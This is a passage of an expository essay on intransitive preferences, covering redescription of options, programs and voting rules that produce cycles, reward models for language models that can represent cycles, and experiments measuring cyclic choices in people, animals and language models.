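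This also shows what a defender of transitivity should reject, namely the description of her options as A, B and C. She never had a preference for betting on A over betting on B, whatever the race. There are six bets, and she ranks them by her chance of winning:

1. B against C (0.64)
2. A against B, and C against A (0.6)
3. A against C, and B against A (0.4)
4. C against B (0.36)

Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that nothing is wrong with her preferences. They find a version of Blyth's pie example less convincing. In it, apple is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry is usually tastier than cherry, and cherry is usually tastier than apple. Someone who always picked whichever of two pies was more likely to be tastier would also choose in a cycle. But most people care how good their own pie is, not just whether it is better than the one they turned down.

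Regret makes some choices more like the race than like the pies. Suppose each column below has a probability of 1/3.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 2 | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| 3 | $200 | $300 | $100 |

The three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. But gamble 1 pays $100 more than gamble 2 on blue and green, and $200 less on red. Someone who would rather have two chances of being $100 ahead than one chance of being $200 ahead will choose gamble 1 over gamble 2. For the same reason she will choose gamble 2 over gamble 3, and gamble 3 over gamble 1. We could remove this cycle too, by counting "$100 when I could have had $300" as a different outcome from "$100 when I could have had $200". Bar-Hillel and Margalit end by suggesting that choices may form cycles even if preferences never do.

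### Staying home, Rome and mountaineering

The best-known example of this kind of redescription is Broome's. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. But when his choice is between mountaineering and staying home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying home would be cowardly. This seems to be a cycle:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

According to Maurice, though, it has four members. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome is just a quiet holiday, while staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is an act of cowardice. His preferences are then

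home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering),

which is an ordinary ranking.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a similar case of Sen's. A guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples and the host gets the other one, the guest politely takes the small one. Taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one, so it is reasonable to count that as a different outcome from taking the big apple over an orange.

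### If every difference counts

The academic could use the same defence and say that she prefers "A when the alternative is B" to "B when the alternative is A", "B when the alternative is C" to "C when the alternative is B", and "C when the alternative is A" to "A when the alternative is C". These three preferences involve six different options, so they don't form a cycle. But as Baumann observes, someone who ranked the contracts in the ordinary way would also have only three unconnected preferences. If options are described this way, nobody could violate transitivity in choices between two options, and even a perfectly transitive person would satisfy it only trivially.

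If any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, we can redescribe every pattern of choice to fit a transitive ranking, so the transitivity axiom rules out none of them. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

Another way to redescribe a cycle is to include the time at which each preference holds. According to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied that a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose sensibly makes the same round trip, even though it takes time and money.

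The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) extends this reply to every possible series of choices. Suppose someone pays $50 for each leg of the trip round the three cities. If the options are entire histories of the world, this traveller may simply prefer histories that contain a round trip. Whatever an agent does, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent does it. If the options are instead states of the world at a single moment, the traveller never returns to the same one, because by the end of the trip they are older and remember the journey.

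We could decide to ignore sunburn and memories, but no coherence theorem requires it. We also can't exclude all preferences about histories, because some sensible goals are about histories. For example, an author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment might not contain enough information to determine whether the author succeeded.

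Specifying the time helps to some extent. If we ask Armstrong's commuter to rank the three cities for nine o'clock next Monday, San Francisco comes first and no cycle appears. Someone with Omohundro's preferences for that same hour would still have a cycle, and a travel agent could keep selling them tickets to a different city. But that person could still deny that their preferences were cyclic if they cared about which tickets they had already traded. To rule that out, we have to say which differences between options may count.

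### Which differences may count?

Broome suggested two ways to do this, both of which Mamou describes. We can count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we can count them as different whenever we like, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Suppose Maurice has no good reason to care about cowardice. On the first proposal, he has only one way of staying home, and his preferences form a cycle of three outcomes. On the second, he has two ways of staying home but must be indifferent between them, so his preferences among the four outcomes still violate transitivity.

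Gustafsson adopts a version of the first proposal, on which we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He needs some such limit for the upfront money pump, because the academic could otherwise claim to dislike "A-minus when I could have kept A" more than plain A-minus. She might then prefer B to the first of these, refuse the first offer and pay nothing. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires her to be indifferent between A-minus with and without the missed chance, since missing a chance to keep A doesn't change the contract she now has. This restates the earlier disagreement about the past in terms of outcomes.

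Gustafsson also uses the principle to test whether Maurice's preferences really form a cycle. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "staying home when the only alternative is Rome", so if his cycle depends on that preference, no money pump can exploit it. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative he had. Someone can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying home without cowardice, perhaps when he has just come back from a much harder climb and nobody could doubt his courage. If he then prefers to stay home, he never had a cycle, but if he still prefers mountaineering, the cycle is real and a money pump can exploit it.

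James Dreier hoped to avoid any rule about what people may care about. On his view, Maurice is rational if he really would prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. He is irrational if he hadn't noticed his cycle or doesn't care which trip he turned down to stay home. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying home, and she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. For her, Rome rather than home changes with the alternative, so Dreier's question about staying home misses her reason. We therefore have to know what Mauricette cares about before we know which question to ask.

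José Luis Bermúdez goes further, holding that a person can rationally have conflicting preferences about a single outcome under different descriptions. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Dohrn replies that Macbeth can't deliberately act on both preferences, and that we can equally well describe him as having conflicting desires but only one preference, which his action reveals. Under Gustafsson's principle, murdering the king and bravely taking the throne can't count as different outcomes unless it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is hard to see how it could be, since both describe killing Duncan.

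The principle doesn't remove the cycle from the academic's preferences either. Contract C has the same title and salary whether she turned down A or B to get it. Thoma's third apartment has the same brick wall outside, and setting 1,000 hurts just as much, whatever the alternative was. Unless these people care about the comparison for its own sake, as someone who feels regret does, their preferences will still form a cycle when their options are described more fully. To say they are wrong, a defender of transitivity has to find fault with one of their preferences.

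The principle also creates a problem for anyone who follows David Hume in thinking that reason never condemns a single preference. On Hume's view, it is not unreasonable even to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds only that a person's preferences must fit together, for instance by being transitive. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this position is unstable. The transitivity requirement rules out no pattern of choice unless there is a limit on which differences make two outcomes distinct. But such a limit allows reason to forbid a preference between two particular outcomes, such as two ways of staying home, which no Humean can accept.

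Mamou defends the moderate Humean by pointing out that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the person choosing. So cowardice belongs in the description only if Maurice cares about it, and we need to know only what he does care about, not what he is allowed to care about. Transitivity then constrains Maurice, because he can't invent a concern to escape it. But it places no limit on someone who sincerely cares about every difference, and we can't tell from Maurice's choices alone whether he has violated it.

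Formal logic can't settle whether Maurice's two ways of staying home are the same option. Deriving a contradiction from a cycle and transitivity requires each term to stand for the same option throughout. If "home" stands for a quiet holiday in one line and an act of cowardice in another, the derivation fails, as any argument does when a word changes meaning between premises. To decide whether the two are the same option, we need to know either what Maurice cares about or what it is reasonable to care about.

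## Can a sound computation produce cyclic preferences?

It is hard to tell whether a cycle in Maurice's preferences comes from a mistake, because we can only guess how he reasons. A short program is easier to judge because we can check every step. Suppose a program takes any two options and computes which ranks higher. We call it sound if it always halts, makes no calculation errors, and never ranks X above Y on one run and Y above X on another. Three simple programs are sound in this sense and still rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

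### Counting votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majority votes can go round in a circle. A program can do the same with three stored rankings:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The program compares two options by counting how many voters rank each one higher. A beats B (only voter 2 disagrees), B beats C (only voter 3 disagrees), and C beats A (only voter 1 disagrees), each by two votes to one. Every voter has a transitive ranking, and the program counts correctly. The committee of four discussed earlier avoided a cycle by requiring a larger majority.

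Edward finds nothing irrational in such a group, since none of its members has cyclic preferences and the rule is fair. One person can do the same calculation, though it is less obvious that the same reasons excuse that person's cycle. Thoma's preferences among the three apartments can be calculated this way, with size, view and commute in place of voters.

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can also produce any other pattern of winners across pairs of options, given the right set of voters. For each pair in which X should beat Y, we can add two voters. One ranks X first, Y second, and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the opposite order, then X, then Y. Both prefer X to Y, and they cancel out on every other pair.

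### Comparing prices

A cycle doesn't need voters. Suppose a shopping program takes the cheaper of two options unless their quality differs by two points or more, in which case it takes the better one. It has three options:

| Option | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

It chooses A over B and B over C because each pair differs in quality by only one point, and C over A because they differ by two. The academic's choices among her contracts fit a rule of the same form.

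The threshold causes the cycle, because A is close to B in quality and B is close to C, but A is not close to C. If price mattered only when two options had exactly the same quality, the program would rank C first, B second and A third, and no set of options could produce a cycle. But the threshold may be sensible if the quality scores are imprecise, as the employer's IQ tests are.

### Scoring pairs

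A program can also represent each option as an arrow of length 1. Let A point at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, so that their coordinates are roughly

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To compare X with Y, the program calculates

s(X, Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

and ranks X higher if the result is positive. For A and B, this is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The scores for B against C and for C against A are also 0.87. In geometrical terms, the score is the sine of the angle from X round to Y, and each step in the cycle is a turn of 120 degrees. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign, so the program can't rank a pair both ways.

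In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn built a theory of preference on functions with this property, called skew-symmetry. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) describes the theory as a generalization of expected utility theory that requires neither transitivity nor independence. An ordinary utility function assigns a number to each option, whereas Fishburn's function φ assigns one to each pair of options. That number is positive if the agent prefers the first option and negative if it prefers the second. To compare two lotteries, we average φ over pairs of prizes, one drawn independently from each lottery.

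Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y) for some utility function u. The numbers round any cycle then add up to zero,

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0,

so they can't all be positive. The scores for the three arrows add up to 2.6.

### Preference models for language models

Researchers have recently used the same formula to train language models. Developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. This model gives each response a single number, its reward. In the model, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it can't represent a cycle.

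*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, and the model scores pairs with the formula above. A score of 0.87 means a 70% chance that someone prefers the first response. If the second number is the same for every response, the score depends only on the difference between the first numbers, as in a Bradley–Terry model.

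They tested both kinds of model on four artificial datasets that contained cycles. Their model predicted every preference correctly. The Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right, as expected, since a single reward can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar data by taking three responses rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and judging each pair by a different quality. A model that does well on such data can represent cycles, but this is not evidence that anyone's preferences contain them. On RewardBench 2, an ordinary test of how well models recognize good responses, Huang and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry model (70.10%) and the two-number model (70.08%) scored almost the same when both used the larger of two language models.

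Two numbers are also too few to represent some patterns of preference. The academic ranked a fourth contract, D, below A, B and C. The score can put all three above D only if their arrows lie within the same half-turn, but arrows that form a cycle spread round the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an option that beats every member of a cycle. Longer lists of numbers help, but for any fixed length Huang and colleagues construct a cycle that no option can beat outright.

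They solve this by adding an ordinary reward to the score. The cyclic part of our score is never more than 1, so D ranks below the other contracts if its reward is more than 1 lower than each of theirs.

### A lottery that loses to nothing

Whichever of A, B and C an agent with a cycle picks, it prefers another. This can change if the agent may also pick a lottery. An equal chance of A, B and C, compared with A for certain, scores

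(1/3)·s(A, A) + (1/3)·s(B, A) + (1/3)·s(C, A) = (0 − 0.87 + 0.87)/3 = 0.

The even lottery also scores zero against B, C and any lottery over the three, so the agent prefers none of them to it. The same holds for the majority vote if we score each pair by votes for minus votes against, and for the price rule if we count each win as 1 and each loss as −1.

A best lottery always exists, though it may be uneven when the scores are unequal. In Fishburn's theory, this follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, illustrate it with 100 delegates who have to divide a nation's budget. One of the four proposals can be left out without affecting the result. Of the other three, A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C 55 to 45, and C beats A 55 to 45. The best mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds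 C.

| Department | A | B | C | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 18.3% |

For example, against A, B's share loses by 40 × 1/6 and C's share wins by 10 × 2/3, so the two cancel out. This calculation relies on strong assumptions about how the delegates compare mixtures. For instance, they can't think that each extra dollar for a department does less good than the last.

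Brandl and Brandt also use mixtures to answer the money pump. An agent with cyclic preferences could pick its favourite mixture and would not want to trade it for any later offer. This works for the budget, because the mixture is itself a budget that the delegates can adopt. It works less well for the academic's contracts, because once the lottery is over, she holds one contract and prefers another. Gustafsson's dean exploits this by charging her a fee to refrain from making an offer after the draw.

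A language model can use a mixture more easily, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the mixture can include several responses from the cycle, so the developer doesn't have to pick one arbitrarily. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents in a similar way in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, and count every agent with a positive share of the best mixture as a winner.

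### Where a contradiction could come from

A correct description of the price rule, including what it does with A, B and C, consists of true sentences, and true sentences never entail a contradiction. The program itself is a model of that description, so we don't need rock-paper-scissors as one. The program's outputs are also true if we read them as reports of the calculation. A is cheaper than B and within a point of it in quality, and C is two points better than A.

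We could even add a routine that runs the rule on all three pairs and derives the sentence "my preferences form a cycle". The derivation would be valid and its conclusion true. The program can derive a contradiction only if we add another axiom, such as "my preferences are transitive". It can then derive both that it ranks A above C and that it doesn't. But that axiom is false, and we can delete it without changing any of the program's preferences.

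A contradiction also follows if the program treats each output as a judgment that one option is better than the other, and has an axiom that betterness is transitive. This time the axiom may be true. Broome would reject one of the judgments, while Temkin would at least consider rejecting the axiom.

Cycles can also cause trouble for other programs that assume transitivity. Insertion sort, a common way to order a list, takes each item in turn and moves it up past any item that ranks below it, stopping at the first one that doesn't. If it uses the price rule on the list A, B, C, it leaves B below A and C below B without comparing C with A, so the list doesn't change. The lists B, C, A and C, A, B don't change either, so the result depends on the starting order, much as the academic's job depended on the order of the dean's offers. Neither program has a bug, but insertion sort guarantees a correct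 order only if the comparisons are transitive, and the price rule wasn't designed to produce transitive comparisons.

A program can also have contradictory axioms and transitive preferences. Suppose it ranks contracts by salary and also stores the three ferry sentences. The contradiction about the Aurora doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on salaries. It would affect the program's choices if the program chose by searching for a proof that one contract is better than another. By explosion, the program could prove from its axioms both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, so its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

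All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Transitive preferences | Cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent axioms** | Ranks contracts by salary, with axioms that are all true | Follows the price rule, with axioms that describe it correctly |
| **Contradictory axioms** | Ranks contracts by salary, with axioms that include the ferry sentences | Follows the price rule, with axioms that describe it correctly but add "my preferences are transitive" |

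### Checking for cycles and checking for contradictions

A finite list of strict preferences is easy to check for cycles. You repeatedly cross out any option that no remaining option beats. If you can cross out everything, there is no cycle, and the order in which you crossed out the options is a ranking that fits the preferences. If you get stuck, every remaining option loses to another remaining option, so if you keep moving from each option to one that beats it, you eventually return to one you have already visited. A computer can do this for a thousand options, with about half a million pairs, in less than a second.

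Economists have a similar test for shoppers. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, we infer that they like the first at least as much, and that they strictly prefer it if the other would have cost less. As *Transitivity of preferences* explains, the economist Sydney Afriat found in 1967 that a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximizing some utility function exactly when no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict preference. This condition has the same form as Suzumura consistency.

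In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can tell, for every set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. This can be derived from Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt. For any program, we can write a finite theory that describes its steps and adds that it never halts. If the program does halt, we can derive that it halts by following its steps, so the theory is inconsistent. If it never halts, its endless run provides a model of the theory, so the theory is consistent. A general test for consistency would therefore also tell us which programs halt.

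We can still confirm that a theory is inconsistent by going through its derivations one by one until we find a contradiction. But if we haven't found one yet, we may have no way of knowing whether to continue.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves everything, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance. A stronger theory may be able to prove that a weaker one is consistent, but then we have to trust the stronger one. By contrast, a program with a finite list of options can check its own preferences for cycles and get the right answer.

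This difference arises more from having infinitely many options than from anything particular to preferences. A truth table can always settle whether a finite set of sentences in propositional logic is consistent, although thirty letters would need over a billion rows. But there is no general test for cycles when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a program ranks larger numbers above smaller ones, except that it ranks n above n + 2 if some other program halts after exactly n steps. It can always compare two numbers by running the other program for a limited number of steps. But its preferences contain a cycle (n + 2 above n + 1, n + 1 above n, and n above n + 2) only if the other program eventually halts, and there may be no way to find out whether it does.

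### Repairing a cycle

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an online essay, is about how to turn cyclic preferences into a ranking. It takes the axioms as a goal without trying to defend them. It represents preferences as a diagram with an arrow from each option to every option it beats, and looks for the rankings that change the fewest arrows.

One method is to try every possible ranking, but ten options already have more than 3.6 million. The essay proves that you get the same results by finding the smallest sets of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, then listing the rankings that fit the remaining arrows. For the academic, both methods return three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Reversing any one of her preferences is enough to break the cycle, so the methods don't determine which one to reverse.

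If we also know how strong each preference is, we can use Hodge decomposition, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the strengths. When we know the strength for every pair, an option's score is just its average margin, counting zero against itself. For the three budgets, the scores are:

- A: (40 − 10)/3 = 10
- B: (10 − 40)/3 = −10
- C: (10 − 10)/3 = 0

The resulting ranking is A, C, B. Based on the scores, A should beat B by 20, C should beat B by 10, and A should beat C by 10. The actual margins each differ from these by 20, in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. So the scores capture the transitive part of the delegates' preferences, and the differences form an even cycle. Huang and colleagues divide preferences the same way in their model, using the reward for the transitive part and the arrows for the cyclic part.

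These repairs can conflict. The ranking A, C, B overturns two of the three majority decisions, although reversing one would break the cycle. The best mixture gives C four times as much weight as A. For the three arrows at equal angles, every average is zero, so Hodge decomposition produces a three-way tie. To choose between the methods, we have to decide whether to care more about the number of preferences we reverse or about their strength.

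### Can evolution favour intransitive choices?

The price rule might be worth using because it is quick, but Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal can choose in cycles even when it maximizes its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. The options an animal doesn't choose now can still affect its future. For example, a dependable source of food may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck, and so change which choice is best.

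McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found intransitive choices in animals that maximize their rate of food gain, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may return. To see how the future can matter, imagine a bird with half an hour to feed before dark. It may find three kinds of food:

- A nut, which provides 30 calories and takes 30 minutes to crack
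- A bush with plenty of berries, which provide 15 calories every 10 minutes
- A beetle, which provides 20 calories in 10 minutes but will escape unless the bird eats it first

| Available food | Best plan | Calories | Calories if it starts with the other food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut and berries | Berries for 30 minutes | 45 | 30 |
| Berries and beetle | Beetle, then berries for 20 minutes | 50 | 45 |
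| Beetle and nut | Nut | 30 | 20 |

The bird takes berries over the nut, the beetle over berries, and the nut over the beetle. If all three are available, it starts with the beetle, although it would take the nut if there were no berries.

The bird's preferences need not form a cycle even though these choices do, because it ranks half-hours by the calories they provide, from 50 down to 20. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online post about the 2014 paper, similarly notes that someone can prefer one option to another when they expect more of it later without preferring it in all circumstances. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* adds that in the 2014 model, an extra option can change the choice between two others only when options may be unavailable later. The bird is therefore like the bettor who ranked six bets on three runners.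 The three programs differ because they compare only the two options in front of them and have no future to plan for.

The roundworm *C. elegans* may be more like the programs. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at particular doses, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out a Condorcet cycle, in which worms with different rankings produce a cycle only as a group, and traced the pattern to single sensory neurons.

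The cycle may not help the worms. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes violations of the axioms that natural selection may favour directly from those it produces only indirectly. A cycle among three smells at carefully chosen doses could easily be a side effect of neurons that work well for the smells a worm usually meets.

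## How often do people and language models choose in cycles?

People's preferences are harder to check than a program's because we have to infer them from choices, and people make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes guess.

Suppose someone picks one option from each pair of A, B and C. Each of the three pairs has two possible answers, so there are eight patterns. Six fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles, which run in opposite directions. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

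Occasional slips produce cycles too. Say a person ranks A above B and B above C, but independently picks the wrong option from each pair with probability e. A cycle appears if she slips only on A and C, or if she slips on both of the other pairs and gets A and C right. The total probability is

(1 − e)²·e + e²·(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is 9% for someone who slips one time in ten.

Most experiments also force a choice, so the coffee drinker can't say that two neighbouring cups are equally good and has to guess. A quarter of the time, the two guesses will form a cycle with the real preference for the plain cup over the sweet one.

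### Noise, changes of mind and real cycles

One remedy is to ask each question many times. Under a common test, called weak stochastic transitivity, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also choose A over C at least half the time.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober describe a student whose adviser fails this test. When the student lets her choose between two meeting places, she picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive on each day, but the three rankings combine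 into a cycle, as those of Condorcet's voters do.

They prefer a test that allows for such changes. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so however often a person switches between rankings, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A can't add up to more than 2. The adviser's add up to exactly 2. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, which means he chooses C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but his probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so he can't simply be switching between rankings.

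But he might still have a single ranking. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who always ranks A above B above C, but slips 5% of the time on two of the pairs and 25% of the time on A and C. The total is then 2.15. The test can also miss a real cycle. Someone with the academic's preferences who slipped a third of the time would choose exactly as often in each direction as the adviser who walks to the nearest building, so choice frequencies alone can't distinguish the two.

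### Experiments on people

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment in 1969. He used five gambles, running from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, each with a slightly better chance and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were close together in this series and the better chance when they were far apart. After a preliminary session, he selected eight of 18 volunteers, who each compared all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't remember their answers. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

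In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations was significant under the correct one. But Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that cited him as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice models. They applied their own test to his data and to data from more than 20 other studies. Of the 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, 12 exceeded the test's limits. Four did so significantly, and chance alone would produce about five significant results. They also found no more violations in individuals' choices than they would expect by chance.

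The original pattern has also been difficult to reproduce. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications and reports that the early ones agreed with Tversky, while more recent research cast doubt on his result. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise describes several recent attempts that failed to find the pattern.

This doesn't show that nobody has cyclic preferences, since a real cycle with enough noise passes the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also looked at how long each choice took. People who are close to indifference make more slips and take longer to choose, so if noise causes a cycle, at least one of the choices in it should be slow. They reanalysed two existing data sets of choices between lotteries, counting a decision as fast if it took less than the participant's median time.

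| Average per participant | Data from 2015 | Data from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential cycles | 95 | 306 |
| Cycles in the majority choices | 19.5 | 47.2 |
| Cycles with only fast choices | 10.6 | 42.6 |

Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for about half of the cycles in one data set and nine-tenths of those in the other.

Their full test is stricter. They infer a preference for A over B only if, for every time limit, the person chose A within that limit at least as often as B. If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, then the average strength of preference favours A. For someone who only switches between rankings, the average strengths round a cycle sum to zero, as differences in utility always do, so they can't all be positive.

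If each step in the adviser's daily ranking counts equally, she slightly prefers the alumni centre to the library on two days and strongly prefers the library on the third. Her quickest choices would then be for the library, and the test wouldn't count her changing rankings as a real cycle.

A substantial proportion of the observed cycles passed the full test, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain them. This conclusion assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that decision speed depends only on strength of preference. The second assumption could fail, because someone who looked only at the prizes might decide quickly without caring much about the outcome. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that some people's cycles are more than noise. In the most common cycles, people choose as the academic does with titles and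 salaries. They accept a series of small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the chance of winning, and then accept one large cut in the chance for a large increase in the prize.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had already criticized the 2010 study in a commentary, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. They objected that the study's index for classifying people as intransitive had no basis in a model of choice. This objection doesn't apply to the analysis of response times, which doesn't use the index.

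### Few cycles in language models

Language models are easier to test, because every question can go to a fresh session with no record of earlier answers. But they often pick an option because it comes first or has a particular label. A model that always picked the first option would look transitive if the tester always listed the options in alphabetical order. Careful studies therefore present every pair in both orders.

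*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested ten models: Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 (8B), Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Phi-3 mini and medium, Gemma 2 (9B), GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2 (B stands for billion parameters). The models compared summaries by coherence, documents by relevance, and events by their order in time and causation. Their choices contained no cycle in 68% to 97% of sets of five items, depending on the model and the task. Random choices would contain no cycle in only 12% of sets, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices have none.

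When the models reasoned step by step before answering, this share fell in 29 of 30 cases and stayed the same in the other. For Llama 2 (7B) on summaries, it dropped from 88% to 43%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may lead a model to use different standards for different comparisons.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders, and calculated how often three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate was lower for more capable models and below 1% for the largest.

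They infer that large models have coherent values, which a utility function can represent. The rate of cycles is certainly far below the 25% that choosing by coin toss would produce. But three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often be far apart in value, and even a noisy chooser seldom forms a cycle among such options. The academic's cycle depends on three contracts close enough that either title or salary could decide the choice.

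### Transitive choices that depend on the wrong things

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) used options that do involve close trade-offs. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, some dating from 2024, to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its risk, measured as standard deviation (10% to 55%). The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

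To measure transitivity, the researchers took sets of three portfolios in which two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the third choice agreed. Random choices would score 0.5. They also gave the models two identical portfolios labeled with different letters, where a score of 1 means the models chose each letter equally often and 0 means they always chose the same one. In another test, they added a third portfolio with worse return and risk than both others and measured whether it changed the odds between those two, with a score of 1 meaning no change.

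| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
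| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Most models were almost perfectly transitive, and all twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when the portfolios were identical, nine models scored below 0.1, which means they put more than 95% of the probability on one letter. Adding a worse option also affected the choice between the other two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is what we would get if the addition changed the odds between them about fifteenfold.

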